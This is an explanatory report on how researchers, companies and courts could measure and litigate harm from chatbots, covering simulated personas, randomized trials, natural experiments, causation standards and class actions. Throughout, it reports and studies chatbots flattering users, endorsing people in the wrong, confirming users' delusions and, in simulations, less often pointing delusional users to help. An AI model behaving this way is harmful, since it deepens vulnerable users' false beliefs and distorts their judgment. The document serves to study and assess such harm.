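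A comparison between simulated users can still be valid if both sides are somewhat unrealistic in the same way. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 personas from features of 40 reported cases and simulated each one with and without a delusion, keeping the intended level of distress the same. They ran 4,200 conversations with six models, all ending with the user talking about self-harm, suicide or hurting someone. In that final phase, the small open model OLMo-3-7B directed the user to help in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more often when there was a delusion.

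Two raters with training in clinical psychology checked whether the simulated users' messages matched their instructions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the ratings agreed with the instructions at 0.81 for distress and 0.57 for delusion. The raters evidently got the wrong impression from some messages about whether the user was delusional. Such mismatches would tend to make the two sets of conversations more alike, so they probably didn't create the large difference for OLMo. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that the messages are more stylized than real ones and that the study didn't measure what happens to patients.

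Real transcripts provide some support for the simulated comparisons. Among the nine chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested, Grok 4 behaved worst, and GPT-5 did better than the older GPT-4o. When Moore and colleagues used the histories of people who had been harmed, Grok 4.20 had the highest rate of delusion-related behavior, at about 70%, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The agreement is only rough, because the versions differ and Moore's team deliberately selected harmful conversations, but the two methods could easily have ranked the models in opposite orders.

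The scores are less stable. Weilnhammer's team graded concerning behavior from 1 (none) to 10, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02. When GPT-5 replaced the original simulated user and grader, Claude's score rose to 1.9. That was still lower than any other chatbot's original score, but the team reports this check only for Claude, and the other chatbots' scores might have changed too.

### From personas to a population

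Even perfectly realistic personas don't produce a population estimate by themselves. As with types of prompt, researchers have to weight each persona's rate by its share of real conversations. Suppose that researchers test two imaginary chatbots with three personas and get these results:

| Persona | Harmful conversations per 100,000, chatbot A | Harmful conversations per 100,000, chatbot B | Share of conversations, population 1 | Share of conversations, population 2 |
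|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday user | 10 | 30 | 98.9% | 99.79% |
| User in distress | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.2% |
| User with growing delusions | 30,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

If the researchers run each persona equally often and take the average, chatbot A is harmful in about 10.7% of conversations and chatbot B in 3.7%, but neither figure describes any real group of users. In population 1, chatbot A's rate is 0.989 × 10 + 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.001 × 30,000, or about 60 per 100,000, and chatbot B's is about 50. In population 2, chatbot A's rate is 17 and chatbot B's is 33, so chatbot A is safer overall, although it is still three times as dangerous for people with growing delusions.

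The simulation can't show which population is the real one. Neither can OpenAI's estimate of how many weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, because it counts people and these weights are shares of conversations. In population 1, doubling the share for growing delusions from 0.1% to 0.2% raises chatbot A's rate from 60 to 90 per 100,000.

A study made up entirely of vulnerable personas would leave out everyday users, who account for more than half of chatbot A's harmful conversations in population 2 and about nine tenths of chatbot B's. Including everyday users would require a large sample, because under the rule of three, researchers would need 30,000 everyday conversations without a failure to show that their failure rate is below 10 per 100,000.

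Running the same personas more often doesn't make them more representative. Suppose researchers could draw 30 personas at random from all vulnerable users, and the correlation between conversations by the same persona, ρ, was 0.3. By the design-effect formula, the sample would never provide more information than 30/0.3 = 100 independent conversations, however many times they ran each persona. In practice, researchers choose personas because they are clinically interesting, not at random, so even 100 is an overestimate.

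### What a simulation should pass first

A claim about relative risk compares two rates, for example by saying that one chatbot reinforces delusions twice as often as another. If a simulation exaggerates both rates by the same factor, the ratio is still correct. To make such a claim credible, researchers should check that:

- Raters who haven't seen the instructions can recognize each persona's important traits, including how openly the user talks about danger.
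- The grader makes errors at similar rates for both chatbots, according to people who have read a sample of each one's conversations.
- The result holds when a different model plays the user, preferably one from a company that made neither chatbot.
- Real users produce the same result on a smaller set of cases.

The last check is the most important, since several simulators may all share the same unrealistic politeness. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a selection of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the agents' ranking changes. Researchers can't recruit people to have a psychotic episode, but they can replay donated conversations, as Moore's team did. Researchers should also limit their claim to what they tested. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the chatbots through the API, so their results don't cover ChatGPT with its memory turned on.

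To support a claim about prevalence, meaning how common the harm is among all users, researchers also have to know what share of real conversations each persona represents and how uncertain that share is. The personas have to cover everyone who uses the product, and the simulated conversations need realistic lengths and a realistic mix of people who confide in the chatbot and people who don't. The test also has to run on the product as users get it, with its system prompt, memory and safety filters.

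Finally, the simulation should predict a harm rate that someone can check. A developer could simulate the users of a model that is already on the market, register the predicted rate and compare it with the rate in the logs, as Williams and colleagues did for replay. If the predictions were close for several models in a row, that would be some reason to trust the simulation's estimate for the next one. Outsiders would need access to the logs to do the same.

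## How can outputs be tied to injuries in people?

An exact count of harmful replies wouldn't show how many people a chatbot has hurt. If a chatbot tells 1,000 people to stop taking their medication, some will ignore it, some will ask a doctor and some will have stopped already. Only those who stop because of the reply and become ill as a result are injured. A chatbot can also harm someone even if none of its replies looks harmful, for example if months of pleasant conversation lead them to stop seeing friends.

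Counts of distressed users, such as OpenAI's, don't settle the matter either, because they don't show whether the chatbot made anyone worse.

### Why heavy users may be worse off anyway

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The chatbots may be displacing friends, but people with few friends may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot, and an illness or a divorce could make someone both use a chatbot more and feel worse. Factors like these, which affect both chatbot use and well-being, are called confounders.

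Confounding can produce a strong association between chatbot use and injury even when the chatbot causes no injuries. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on anyone's mental health. In a population of 100,000, 10,000 people are already in distress, and 40% of them use the chatbot heavily, compared with 10% of everyone else. Over a year, 10% of the distressed people and 1% of the others have a mental health crisis, however much they use the chatbot. There are then 13,000 heavy users, of whom 490 (3.8%) have a crisis. Among the other 87,000 people, 1,410 (1.6%) do. Heavy users are 2.3 times as likely to have a crisis, but only because a larger share of them were already in distress.

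In this example, researchers could remove the illusion by comparing distressed people only with other distressed people. But they can adjust only for what they have measured, and a questionnaire may miss early signs of an illness that is already changing how someone uses a chatbot.

### Randomizing the system

To find out what a chatbot does to people, researchers have to compare how those people fared with how they would have fared over the same period with no chatbot, or with a different version. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the groups then fare differently by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference.

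A controlled trial can test whether a chatbot harms people even when every participant sees different text, because the treatment is the chatbot as a whole, including its random variation and personalization. Trials of psychotherapy work the same way. No two patients hear the same words from a therapist, but researchers can still compare patients who got therapy with patients on a waiting list.

However, such a trial doesn't reveal which replies caused the harm. Comparing participants who got bad replies with those who didn't would bring confounding back, because the replies depend partly on what people type. For example, someone who is already delusional is more likely to get a reply that confirms a delusion.

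Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three randomized experiments on sycophancy with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the difference between the sycophantic and critical versions on scales from 1 to 7.

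| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral style of reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labeled as coming from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Every participant in the live chats had a different conversation, but the effect was still clear, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 1.26 for the first outcome. The effects were at most half as large as in the first experiment, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own conflicts than about imaginary ones. An experiment in which everyone reads a prepared reply may therefore exaggerate the effects of real use.

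Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so it wasn't an extreme case.

The experiments had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their conflicts. The main outcomes were ratings given right after one conversation, not whether anyone later apologized or lost a friend. Cheng and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people. The experiments are strong evidence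 that a design trait changes people's judgment, but not yet evidence of an injury.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

A longer trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI measured outcomes closer to injury. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing one kind of chatbot (text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice) with one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic).

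The differences between the conditions were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people who used text. On a scale of emotional dependence from 1 to 5, they ended up 0.07 to 0.11 points lower. People with personal topics scored 0.03 points higher on loneliness than people who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points lower on dependence. For comparison, the standard deviation of loneliness scores at the start was 0.77.

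Even these figures aren't pure comparisons of randomized groups, because the researchers adjusted them for how long people chatted each day. The type of chatbot affected that time. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes a day therefore means comparing typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen users of text, which undoes some of the benefit of randomizing.

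Fang and colleagues also found that people who chatted longer were lonelier, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot. However, participants chose how long to chat, so this result is open to the same confounding as a survey. Some people may have talked to ChatGPT more because they were having a bad month.

Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socializing. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the researchers couldn't tell whether it or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. The trial can show whether one version of ChatGPT is worse than another, but not whether using ChatGPT is worse than not using it.

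### Compared with what?

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) shows why a control group matters. Researchers randomly gave some students access to Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, presumably because students were making friends, but it fell significantly faster among students with the app, whose resilience also improved. Without the control group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole decline in loneliness.

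The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings. The researchers analyzed everyone assigned to the app, however little each person used it, which keeps the groups comparable. Participants opened it on about 3.5 days a week on average, although the study required only two.

Whether a chatbot looks good or bad can also depend on what it is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews an experiment in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as well as talking to a stranger. In another study, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, though the human pairs had the advantage of having met briefly beforehand. A company and a plaintiff could therefore each accurately cite a result that supports their side.

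*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* reports that Woebot and Wysa, two chatbots built for mental health, may help with depression and anxiety, but it describes the evidence as preliminary. Results for such chatbots don't apply to general chatbots, which companies design for many other purposes.

A chatbot that benefits people on average could also severely injure a few of them, and trials of this size would miss those injuries. If none of 981 participants became psychotic, researchers could use the rule of three to exclude only rates above about 0.3% a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot raises a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, they would need about 23,500 people in each group.

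### When the company changes the product

The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains to judges that most studies of toxic substances in human populations are observational, because researchers can't deliberately expose people to a suspected poison. The same limit applies to severe harm from chatbots, but companies keep changing their products. Some of these changes act as natural experiments because they alter what people are exposed to, for reasons unrelated to how those people are doing.

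OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is an obvious case to study, because it lasted only a few days and users hadn't chosen it. To allow for weekends, investigators could compare outcomes during the update with outcomes on the same days of the week before and after it. If the update harmed people quickly, the rate of injuries should have risen when OpenAI released it and fallen after the company withdrew it.

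The episode was too short to reveal harm that takes months to develop, and national statistics are too crude to detect more immediate harm. Suppose a country has 2,000 psychiatric emergencies a day, or 8,000 in four days. Chance alone would often move that total by 175 in either direction, so 100 extra emergencies caused by the update wouldn't stand out. Investigators would do better with records that identify ChatGPT users. They would also have to account for publicity, because people were probably more likely to report ChatGPT's flattery after reading about it.

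When a company releases a feature in stages, the users who don't have it yet can serve as a comparison group for the same dates. OpenAI gave its 2026 memory system to paying users in the United States before it reached other countries and free accounts. Paying users may differ from free users in many ways, so comparing the two groups' injury rates directly could be misleading. Researchers can instead compare how much each group's rate changed from before the release to after it, a method called difference-in-differences.

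For example, suppose the share of users who report acting on bad advice rises from 2.0% to 2.6% among paying users after they get the new memory, and from 1.5% to 1.8% among free users who are still waiting. The estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 percentage points. This assumes that without the new memory, both shares would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the two shares changed by similar amounts in earlier months. But if paying users also got a new model in the same week, researchers can't use this method to separate the effects of the model and the memory.

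Companies can assign versions at random in A/B tests instead of relying on such accidents. To detect an increase in risk from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000, a test would need about 2.4 million people in each group, which is feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users but not for a university.

Whether an A/B test detects harm depends on what the company measures. OpenAI said the users who got the GPT-4o update early seemed to like it. This is consistent with the experiments on sycophancy. Cheng's participants rated the flattering replies as better and said they were about 13% more likely to come back. A company that judges versions by satisfaction and return visits may therefore choose the more harmful one.

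The random assignment remains useful after the test is over. If the company kept a list of which accounts got which version, investigators could compare the two groups on other outcomes, such as signs in the logs that users acted on a false belief, or answers to a follow-up survey. They should include everyone assigned to each version, not just those who kept using it. They also need outcomes recorded outside the chatbot, because a user who stopped using it after going into hospital looks the same in the logs as one who lost interest.

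An A/B test can't detect harm that both versions cause equally, because it measures only the difference between them. To measure that harm, the company would need a group with no chatbot, or at least a group without the feature suspected of causing it.

### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Health records can show severe injuries that no trial would be allowed to cause. Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 patients (Fortune, 2026) in a regional psychiatric service for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often worse or more fixed delusions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, said the study supported their hypothesis that chatbots can seriously harm people with mental illness (Fortune, 2026).

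Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives about 1 in 1,400 psychiatric patients. This isn't the risk of using a chatbot, because nobody knows how many of those patients used one. If a fifth did, the figure would be 1 in 284 users. The count of 38 is also uncertain. PsyPost points out that doctors in this service don't routinely ask about chatbots, so they record chatbot use only when it comes up. The search terms would also have missed patients who talked about other products by name.

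The number of such notes rose over time, but that doesn't prove the harm became more common. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says part of the increase is probably due to greater awareness among staff. He also thinks the study found only "the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible, but a count like this can't show how many cases were missed. The researchers say they haven't documented a direct causal link. Some of these patients might have got worse without a chatbot.

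A case count without a denominator can still show that clinicians have seen the problem repeatedly in people with a recorded diagnosis, which is better evidence than anonymous stories online. It can also show what kind of harm to look for. If the service began asking every new patient about chatbot use, researchers could calculate and compare rates for users and non-users, though they would still have to deal with confounding.

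### From a group to one person

Plaintiffs in cases about toxic substances have to prove both general causation, meaning that an exposure can cause a kind of injury in a population, and specific causation, meaning that it caused a particular person's injury. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the manual that American judges use, explains that studies of populations address only general causation.

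To judge general causation, epidemiologists start with an association and ask whether anything else could explain it. Green and colleagues list nine considerations, including whether the exposure came first, whether other studies found the same thing, whether more exposure brings more disease, and whether the risk falls when exposure stops. No formula exists for combining them. Applying them to chatbots also takes care. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, for example, people who chatted longer had worse outcomes, which looks like an effect of dose but may be due to confounding.

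Courts have tried to get from the population to the individual with a measure called relative risk, or RR, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If 30 in 100,000 users of a chatbot have a psychotic episode in a year, compared with 10 in 100,000 similar people who don't use it, the relative risk is 3. Ten of the 30 cases would have happened anyway, so the chatbot accounts for the other 20. The attributable fraction is the share of exposed people's cases that the exposure accounts for:

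(RR − 1) / RR

In this example, if we know nothing else about an injured user, the chance that the chatbot caused the injury is about 67%. At a relative risk of 2, the chance would be exactly 50%. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so some courts allow a jury to find specific causation when the relative risk is above 2.

Other courts have treated a relative risk of 2 as a minimum. The legal blog Schachtman Law lists *Pozefsky v. Baxter Healthcare* (2001), in which a federal court in New York said that epidemiological evidence must show a relative risk greater than 2 to be sufficient. Green and colleagues cite courts that have rejected any fixed threshold, including one that warned even a figure above 2 may not be enough. The manual's 2025 edition keeps much of the old epidemiology chapter, according to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference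 Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*.

The calculation is meaningless unless the association is causal. In the imaginary population at the start of this section, heavy users had a relative risk of 2.3, which gives an attributable fraction of 57%. A court that relied on that figure would hold the chatbot responsible for injuries it did not cause.

### When the average hides who is at risk

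A relative risk is also an average, and chatbot harm may fall mainly on a small group. Green and colleagues quote an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 is the average of a fivefold risk for 10% of people and a 1.1-fold risk for the rest. In the table, an imaginary chatbot A has those risks, and an imaginary chatbot B harms only the vulnerable group. In these examples, everyone would face the same risk without a chatbot.

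| Group | Relative risk, chatbot A | Attributable fraction, chatbot A | Relative risk, chatbot B | Attributable fraction, chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable 10% of users | 5 | 80% | 16 | 94% |
| Other 90% | 1.1 | 9% | 1 | 0% |
| All users | 1.5 | 33% | 2.5 | 60% |

A court that required an average above 2 would reject every claim against chatbot A, including those from vulnerable users whose injuries the chatbot very probably caused. It would accept every claim against chatbot B, although 36% of the injured users are in the group that chatbot B doesn't affect.

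The obvious remedy is to use the relative risk for people like the plaintiff, such as those with a history of psychosis who talk to the chatbot for hours a day, but this estimate is less precise because narrower groups contain fewer cases. People in the same group may also have received very different replies. Logs can show what the plaintiff was told, but comparing people by the replies they got would bring confounding back.

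A chatbot might also help some people and hurt others, in which case the harm may not show up in the average. Suppose that 20 in 100,000 people would have a crisis without a chatbot. The chatbot prevents ten of these crises by comforting people at the right moment, and causes ten others by feeding delusions. Users still have 20 crises per 100,000, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero, even though the chatbot caused half of those crises.

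An exposure can be the probable cause of an injury even when the relative risk (RR) is below 2, as *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) explains that population data can at best give a range for the chance that an exposure caused one person's injury. The bottom of that range is 1 − 1/RR, or zero if that is negative, according to *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021). When RR is above 1, this equals the attributable fraction. For a rare injury, the top of the range is 100%, so with an RR of 1.5 the chance could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, even if the study is free of confounding. The range also doesn't settle how to treat someone who would have become ill eventually but did so sooner because of the chatbot.

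Evidence about the individual can narrow the range. Doctors list the known causes of an injury and try to rule out all but one. In an example from Green and colleagues, genetics accounts for half the cases of a disease that occur without the exposure. If tests rule out genetics in a patient, a relative risk above 1.5 may be enough to make the exposure the more likely cause. This method works poorly when most causes are unknown. It also can't establish general causation, because ruling out other causes doesn't show that the exposure can cause the injury.

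Psychosis will often have a competing cause that doctors can't rule out. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose delusions a chatbot had supported. Drugs were also involved, and the clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors in the patient's behavior, engagement with treatment and deteriorating mental state, not as the primary cause.

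## Can a court treat millions of different conversations as one case?

Proving what caused one person's injury takes experts, medical records and a lot of money. In the United States, a few plaintiffs can instead file a class action on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. A single trial or settlement can then decide the claims of people who have never spoken to a lawyer. A judge must first agree that the claims belong together, a decision called class certification.

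### What plaintiffs have to show

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the requirements for a class action in federal court. The class must be too large for everyone to sue together by name. Its representatives must have claims typical of the class, and they and their lawyers must protect the other members' interests. The members must also share at least one question of law or fact. If they want money, they usually have to show that the shared questions predominate over the individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives.

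A question is common only if a single answer would settle something important for everybody. "Did the company know that this version confirmed users' delusions?" might qualify, but "Did all of these people use ChatGPT?" doesn't. Predominance depends on how much work remains after the court has answered the common questions. If a jury needed three weeks to judge a chatbot's design and then one day for each of a million users, the trial would take 4,000 years in a court that sits 250 days a year.

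A class that wants only an injunction, such as an order to add a warning, doesn't have to show predominance.

Three Supreme Court rulings matter most for chatbots. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who worked for Walmart wanted to sue on behalf of about 1.5 million current and former employees over pay and promotion. Walmart left most of these decisions to local managers. The Court rejected the class because different managers may have had different reasons and no common policy tied their decisions together. It said that a biased test given to all applicants could support a class action.

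In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at a pork plant wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson hadn't recorded that time, so an expert made 744 video observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day for two departments and about 21 for a third. The Court let more than 3,000 workers rely on these averages, although some workers were faster than others.

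*Dukes* also rejected a plan to try a sample of the women's claims and apply the results to the rest, which the Court called "Trial by Formula". In *Tyson Foods*, the Court let the pork workers use the expert's averages together because each of them could have used those averages in a lawsuit of their own, since the employer had failed to keep records. The Court explained that *Dukes* was different because one Walmart employee couldn't have proved that her own manager discriminated against her by showing how other managers treated other women.

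The same test works for samples of chatbot conversations. If a random sample showed that a chatbot often agrees with users who describe delusions, one injured user could offer the sample as evidence that the design is dangerous, and so could a class. Neither could use it to prove what the chatbot told a particular person. That person's own log would be much better evidence, although a court might be more willing to accept an average if the company had deleted logs it was required to keep.

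The third decision, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), concerns class members who weren't injured. A credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The company sent the reports of only 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period in question. The Court held that every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages, and that the other 6,332 (77%) had no such injury. It left open whether plaintiffs have to exclude uninjured members before a court certifies the class. In 2025 the Court took up that question in *Labcorp v. Davis* but dismissed the case without answering it.

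Under *TransUnion*, a risk of future harm may justify an injunction, but doesn't by itself justify damages. This is a serious problem for a damages claim on behalf of all users. About 1% of the imaginary chatbot's 100 million users had a harmful conversation in a year, so 99% of the class would have had none, and some of the remaining 1% would have ignored the reply.

### One product or a million conversations?

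The best argument for a class starts with the company's conduct. The company trained the model, chose its default behavior, wrote the warnings and decided what to test. Whether the design was unreasonably dangerous, and whether the company knew, depends on those decisions, not on the individual user. If users sued separately, each jury would hear from the same engineers and read the same internal emails. A chatbot's replies all come from the same model, so they are more like the results of the biased test than the decisions of Walmart's managers, who each used their own judgment.

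Random variation doesn't weaken this argument much. In the earlier refund example, every customer faces the same 1.9% chance of a denial, which an expert can measure, so customers who get different answers are still subject to the same policy.

Product changes, such as OpenAI's repeated updates to GPT-4o, are a bigger difficulty. Plaintiffs could avoid this problem by defining the class narrowly, for example as everyone who used ChatGPT on the weekend after the April 2025 rollout. Members of that class would have used much the same product, but the definition would be a poor fit for people whose delusions developed over several months.

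The company's best argument against a single case is that each user's claim depends on different facts. One user might have asked about a drug dose, while another spent months discussing a conspiracy. Some might already have been ill, and some might have acted on a reply that others laughed at. A jury would have to decide what the chatbot told each person, whether they relied on it and what would have happened otherwise. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a settlement class of people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposures, illnesses and smoking histories differed, and chatbot conversations vary at least as much.

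The company's argument probably defeats a single damages class for claims over suicide, psychosis or bad medical advice. It is weaker for other claims, because differences between conversations matter only if plaintiffs must prove something that depends on them. Suppose five million subscribers pay $20 a month for a chatbot that its maker advertises as safe, and a hidden flaw makes it worth 2% less. Each subscriber overpays by 40 cents a month, whatever the chatbot told them. Nobody would sue alone over 40 cents, but together the subscribers lose $2 million a month.

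In *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court required a damages model to match the plaintiffs' theory of the case, so an expert would have to isolate that flaw's effect on the price. Free users would get nothing from such a class because they didn't pay. A subscriber who suffered a psychotic episode would get the same 40 cents a month as every other subscriber.

Plaintiffs could also try to limit the class to people who received a harmful reply, but they would then have to find those people. The imperfect grader from the earlier example would flag about 53 million of the imaginary chatbot's 52 billion conversations a year, and fewer than 2% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. Checking them at two minutes each would take 880 people a full year. Investigators can estimate a rate from a sample, but they can't identify every victim that way.

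As a compromise, a judge can certify an issue class, which covers only a shared question, such as whether a particular version of the model was defective, and leaves injuries and damages to separate trials. Rule 23 allows this, though appeals courts disagree about whether plaintiffs can use it when the case as a whole fails the predominance test.

Users may also have given up the right to join a class action. Many companies' terms of service require private arbitration of individual disputes, and courts generally, but not always, enforce these clauses. In a proposed class action over automatic renewals of SuperGrok subscriptions, a judge refused to send the case to arbitration because the notice of the terms on Grok's sign-up page wasn't conspicuous enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

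### The lawsuit against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in San Francisco, is the closest AI case on whether a shared system gives people's claims enough in common to be treated as one case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. He and other applicants allege that the software's AI features discriminate.

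In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which people have to opt into. At this first stage, the plaintiffs mainly had to make plausible allegations that they were in a similar position, a much easier test than Rule 23. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) treats Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" and answers three objections about individual differences:

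- Employers can switch the AI features off. Lin limited the group to people whose applications the AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened.
- The effect may vary between employers. Statistics can still show whether the system puts older applicants at a disadvantage overall.
- Some applicants weren't qualified. That may affect their damages, but the injury behind their request for an injunction is having to compete on unequal terms, which doesn't depend on whether they would have got the job.

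Lin cited *Tyson Foods* for the point that if the plaintiffs fail to prove a disparity, they all fail together, so weak statistics aren't a reason to split up the case.

More than 15,000 people have since joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked for certification under Rule 23, and on November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue, that employers make the hiring decisions, and that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined.

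Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This proves little, because most applications fail. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance, only about 1 in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offers, so luck alone would be an unlikely explanation for Mobley's record. But chances differ widely between applicants and jobs, and his record isn't enough to tell whether the reason was discrimination, his qualifications or strong competition.

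Better evidence would compare how the software scored older and younger applicants with similar qualifications. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, and that their expert didn't analyze age and declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs also can't use Workday's own bias tests, because a judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects that data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If Workday is right about the expert, the plaintiffs may be able to point to a common system but have no measurement of how it affects older applicants.

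A chatbot case would be harder in one important way, because a claim that a chatbot caused someone's psychosis is about one person. Age discrimination of this kind, known as disparate impact, is a claim about a group, so plaintiffs have to prove a difference in rates. On the other hand, a chatbot's replies go straight to the user, so its maker can't blame an employer for the final decision.

### Knowing how many people, but not which ones

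Legal scholarship on AI and class actions describes how AI can make claims either more or less alike. Claims can become more alike when one system replaces many decision-makers. For example, landlords once set their rents separately, but plaintiffs now accuse them of using the pricing software RealPage to keep rents high. AI can also make claims less alike, as when a company replaces a web page that everyone could read with a chatbot that tells each customer something different.

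Lawmakers can influence whether a court can treat many conversations as one case. They can make developers liable for how they build a system, which happens only once, instead of for each output. They can also ban a practice outright, so that nobody has to prove its effects. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant argued that an AI assessment of his video interview was an illegal lie detector test under Massachusetts law. On that theory, every applicant who took the test had the same claim, whatever their score.

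Some wrongs can be detected only across a group. Suppose a broker's chatbot should recommend a high-fee investment to 4,000 customers but, because it is biased, recommends it to 5,000. The bias gave 1,000 people bad advice, but nobody can tell which ones. Each of the 5,000 has only a 20% chance of being one of them, so each would lose a separate lawsuit that required showing that bias more likely than not caused the recommendation. If the bad advice cost each affected person $1,000, the broker would keep $1 million.

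One proposed solution, which scholars first developed for toxic exposures, is to make the company pay the full $1 million and divide it equally, giving each customer $200. Nobody gets full compensation, and 4,000 people get money they don't strictly deserve, but the company pays for all the harm it did. Courts have been reluctant to do this without legislation.

Replay might allow a fairer division. If a customer's conversation leads to the high-fee product in 90% of replays on the real chatbot and 30% on an unbiased version, bias accounts for about two thirds of that customer's chance of getting the recommendation. A customer who gets it 90% of the time on both versions would deserve nothing. However, two equally unbiased versions may recommend the product to the same customer at different rates, so the division would depend partly on which version the expert chose.

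Copyright cases raise the same difficulties. Some legal scholars argue that courts can't properly certify most classes seeking actual damages from AI developers, because a court would have to ask whether each work was in the training data, how it affected the model and what its owner lost. Copyright law also offers statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss, but only to owners who registered their works in time. That leaves out many artists who produce a lot of work or can't afford to register it. These scholars favor issue classes, with neutral experts to help judges understand the technology.

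The argument is persuasive for claims about what a model learned or wrote, but less so for claims about how a company got its data. In July 2025 a federal judge certified a class in *Bartz v. Anthropic* of copyright owners whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The class covered only registered books, and the court could check claims against a list of downloaded files, so nobody had to examine Claude's replies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

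### Separate lawsuits before one judge

Plaintiffs who can't form a class can still share much of the work. In a coordinated proceeding, each person keeps their own lawsuit, but one judge manages all of them, so lawyers collect the company's documents and question its engineers once. The judge may then hold a few test trials, called bellwethers. Their verdicts help both sides estimate what the other cases are worth, but don't decide those cases.

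The social media trials of 2026 show how courts can handle such claims when every user sees something different. On March 25, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable to a 20-year-old woman who said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

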